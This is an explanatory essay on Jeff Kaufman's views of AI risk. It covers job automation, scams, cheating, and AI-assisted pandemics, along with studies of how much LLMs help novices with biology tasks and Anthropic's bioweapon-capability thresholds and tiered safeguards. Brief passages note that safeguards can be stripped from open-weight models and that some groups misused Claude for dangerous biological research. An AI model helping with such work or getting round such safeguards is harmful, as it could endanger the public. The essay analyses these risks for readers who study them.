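- Automated tasks: automation frees people to work on something else. At companies that relied heavily on AI, he wrote, it was already doing most of what programmers had done three to five years earlier, and their job was starting to look much more like management.

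He thought other criticisms were very reasonable, and gave scams, education and employment as examples. Scams have always required labor, which costs money, and many people refuse to do it. AI greatly weakens both limits. Cost and ethics have also limited cheating in school, but Kaufman thought it was nearly inevitable once AI could do homework better than the student. Teachers grade students on a curve against classmates who use AI, students are still developing self-control, and most teachers were not adapting. He expected learning to suffer massively.

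These two criticisms resemble his fears about pandemics and surveillance. A shortage of people both able and willing to do the work has limited scams, cheating, bioterrorism and mass surveillance, and AI can make up the shortage. Complaints about electricity or art don't involve such a shortage, which may be why he took them less seriously.

Kaufman welcomed the automation of tasks, but he expected AI to increase employment initially and then, possibly pretty quickly, to make humans economically marginal. He reconciled these views with an analogy to horses. Railroads and trucks at first increased the demand for horses, which were still better at some of the work. But mechanized transport kept getting cheaper and more capable, and horses became marginal.

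An invented example shows how both stages can happen. A firm sells 100 reports a year, and each takes ten hours of human work, for a total of 1,000 hours. AI takes over eight of the ten hours, the price falls, and customers order 600 reports, which require 1,200 hours of human work. But if AI can later do the other two hours more cheaply than people can, the firm needs no human work, however many reports it sells. The initial rise isn't guaranteed either, since 400 orders would have required only 800 hours.

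In 2017 Kaufman wrote that existing technology was enough to cause massive technological unemployment. In 2025 he still expected people to lose their economic value as workers, but only after a period of rising employment, and he did not say when either would happen. The analogy with horses is limited because people can vote, and can own shares in the companies that replace them or tax those companies. They may therefore have ways to keep a good income after their work loses its value.

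Kaufman was torn about how to treat people who opposed AI for reasons he thought were wrong. He imagined a lever that made AI go faster or slower, and he and these critics agreed on which way to move it. This implies that he wanted AI to slow down, although he did not say by how much or through what policy. Successful political movements usually have to accept allies with very different values. But he thought that reflexively stressing the downsides of change had done real harm by blocking housing, nuclear power plants and genetically modified crops. For the time being, he planned to keep objecting to arguments that seemed wrong, while trying to emphasize points of agreement and not be too adversarial.

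### Is misaligned AI a greater danger than pandemics?

Kaufman wrote in the same post that he had quit his job to work on one of the three dangers. He had left Google to work on pandemic detection, so he must have meant AI-assisted pandemics. But his 2022 announcement of the move gave other reasons and did not mention AI.

Both accounts can be true, because a detection system is useful whether or not AI helped the attacker. But the reasons he gave in 2022 do not show that AI influenced the decision, so his 2025 remark is better evidence of how he saw the problem by then than of why he changed jobs.

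He has clearly said that AI makes engineered pandemics more likely. His choice of career and his 2023 comment that EA was probably putting too much into AI relative to biology show where he thinks he can do the most good. We can't infer from these positions whether he considers misaligned AI a greater danger than pandemics, and he didn't answer that directly in *Conflicted on AI Politics*, his comments on the 2023 career review or his 2026 interview.

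In the 2025 post, Kaufman said he was most worried about all three dangers and did not rank them. He lists pandemics first, and "pandemic generation" is his only example of an existential risk, but this is weak evidence that he fears them most. The example appears in parentheses, next to unemployment as an example of an everyday risk, and someone who works on pandemics would naturally think of them first.

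In the June 2026 interview *Jeff Kaufman*, he said that humanity faces many risks and that stealth pandemics are one of the larger ones "within biology," but he did not rank them against risks outside it. He contrasted them with "some sort of super Ebola," which people would notice and could start working on immediately. A pathogen that spread like HIV, with a long gap between infection and symptoms, could infect nearly everyone before anyone knew about it, and nearly everyone might then die. This is why he works on detection rather than another part of biosecurity. He did not mention AI in the interview.

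Any ranking of AI risk against biological risk also depends on whether AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk or biological risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, a 3% chance of a pandemic caused deliberately or accidentally by someone using AI, and a 2% chance of one caused by someone without it. AI is the larger risk, at 7% to 2%, if AI-assisted pandemics are counted under AI, but biology is larger, at 5% to 4%, if they are counted under biology. Kaufman included them among the dangers of AI in 2025, but in the interview he discussed engineered pandemics simply as a biological risk.

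### How much AI helps people without training

In 2023 Kaufman criticized a hackathon on AI and pandemics for having no control group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) included one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. One group could use the internet but not LLMs, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

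Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from a modest reduction to about 2.6 times as likely. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

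These results are evidence that AI had not removed the practical barriers for ordinary people by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that it made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. The trial may therefore understate what skilled users could do.

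In other respects the trial was easier than a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one process. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. Kaufman's fear was also mainly about future models, which a trial from the summer of 2025 could not test.

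LLMs made a much larger difference when novices worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. However, novices with and without LLMs did about equally well on a test of long-form answers about virology. Together, the studies suggest that LLMs were better at giving novices knowledge than at helping them turn it into laboratory skill.

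The same gap appears in tests of the models. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a test of practical troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, according to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The novices in the laboratory trial could use o3, but it did not significantly improve their chances of finishing. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, a newer OpenAI model scored higher than any the organization had tested before, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models kept gaining knowledge, but these benchmarks don't measure how much of it an untrained person could use.

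### Experts, newer models and safeguards

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. An angry virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than a random person with AI, because the virologist already has the practical skills and can tell when the model is wrong. SecureBio similarly concluded in another model assessment that the potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration."

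In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its Claude models for potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Kaufman's 2025 post referred to "regular people", but these users fit better with his argument in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, where he also worried about the growing number of graduate students with the necessary skills.

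It is also unclear whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks ever, according to Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University. Batalis told Transformer that this was too few to show whether knowledge or something else was the barrier. If hardly any capable people want to attack, AI might add little risk by helping biologists, but it could add much more by giving the same ability to the far larger number of people without training. Kaufman's fear about ordinary people therefore matters even if experts are the more likely attackers today.

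By autumn 2026 Anthropic thought its models had become able to help people with limited training make chemical or biological weapons. It uses two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, with "some uncertainty." It had reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

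The lower threshold comes close to what Kaufman feared, but it also covers known weapons that aren't contagious, including chemical ones. Anthropic judged what a model could do for someone and did not measure how many untrained people succeed with its help. Its judgment can therefore be right even though the earlier trial found no significant effect, particularly since the models are more than a year apart.

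Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again decided that it fell short of the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews such assessments, quoted the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams used the model to write research proposals, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent Claude model. But no proposal had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted the company to explain what result would have changed it. He was also not convinced that its method would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

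Safeguards affect how much of this ability reaches the public. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong protections against biological misuse. Biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is less restricted. This arrangement works only while Anthropic controls the model, so it would not address Kaufman's worry from 2023 that anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights.

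### Why defense may be harder in biology

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and Kaufman thought software had an advantage over biology here. On April 2, 2026, in *More, and More Extensive, Supply Chain Attacks*, he counted cases in which attackers had tampered with widely used open-source software to reach the people who install it. He found two in the first three months of 2026, four in all of 2025 and very few before that. In January he had told a friend he was surprised not to see more AI-enabled cyberattacks. He acknowledged that the start of exponential growth is hard to spot in such noisy data, but he expected the increase to continue if AI was helping the attackers.

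Even so, he expected software security to get worse and then improve. He thought it pretty likely that people were, for the first time, finding security bugs in major software faster than programmers were writing new ones. LLMs are good at the close reading needed to notice malicious code, and developers can teach a model to avoid a common mistake much more easily than they can teach every programmer. AI can also help move old programs to safer languages. He ended the post by wishing that defenders in biology had "the same structural advantages."

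Searching for weaknesses can favor defenders in software but attackers in biology. Kaufman pointed out in 2023 that fixes take much longer in biology than in software. That makes it riskier to publicize biological weaknesses. In the 2026 interview, he objected to efforts to collect potentially dangerous pathogens and predict which ones would cause pandemics. He said this work helps if nature is the only adversary but probably makes people less safe once human attackers can learn from it.

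Pandemic detection avoids part of this problem, because defenders can look for unusual genetic sequences without first publishing a list of the most dangerous pathogens. Kaufman thought detection could become good enough that someone would catch any attempt at a stealth pandemic in time to make it fail. Ideally, attackers who knew this would not try. He would count that as success even if another group achieved it, and he wanted other countries to work on detection too. But a warning alone cannot stop a pandemic, so his hope also depends on people having protective equipment, treatments or other ways to limit the spread by then.
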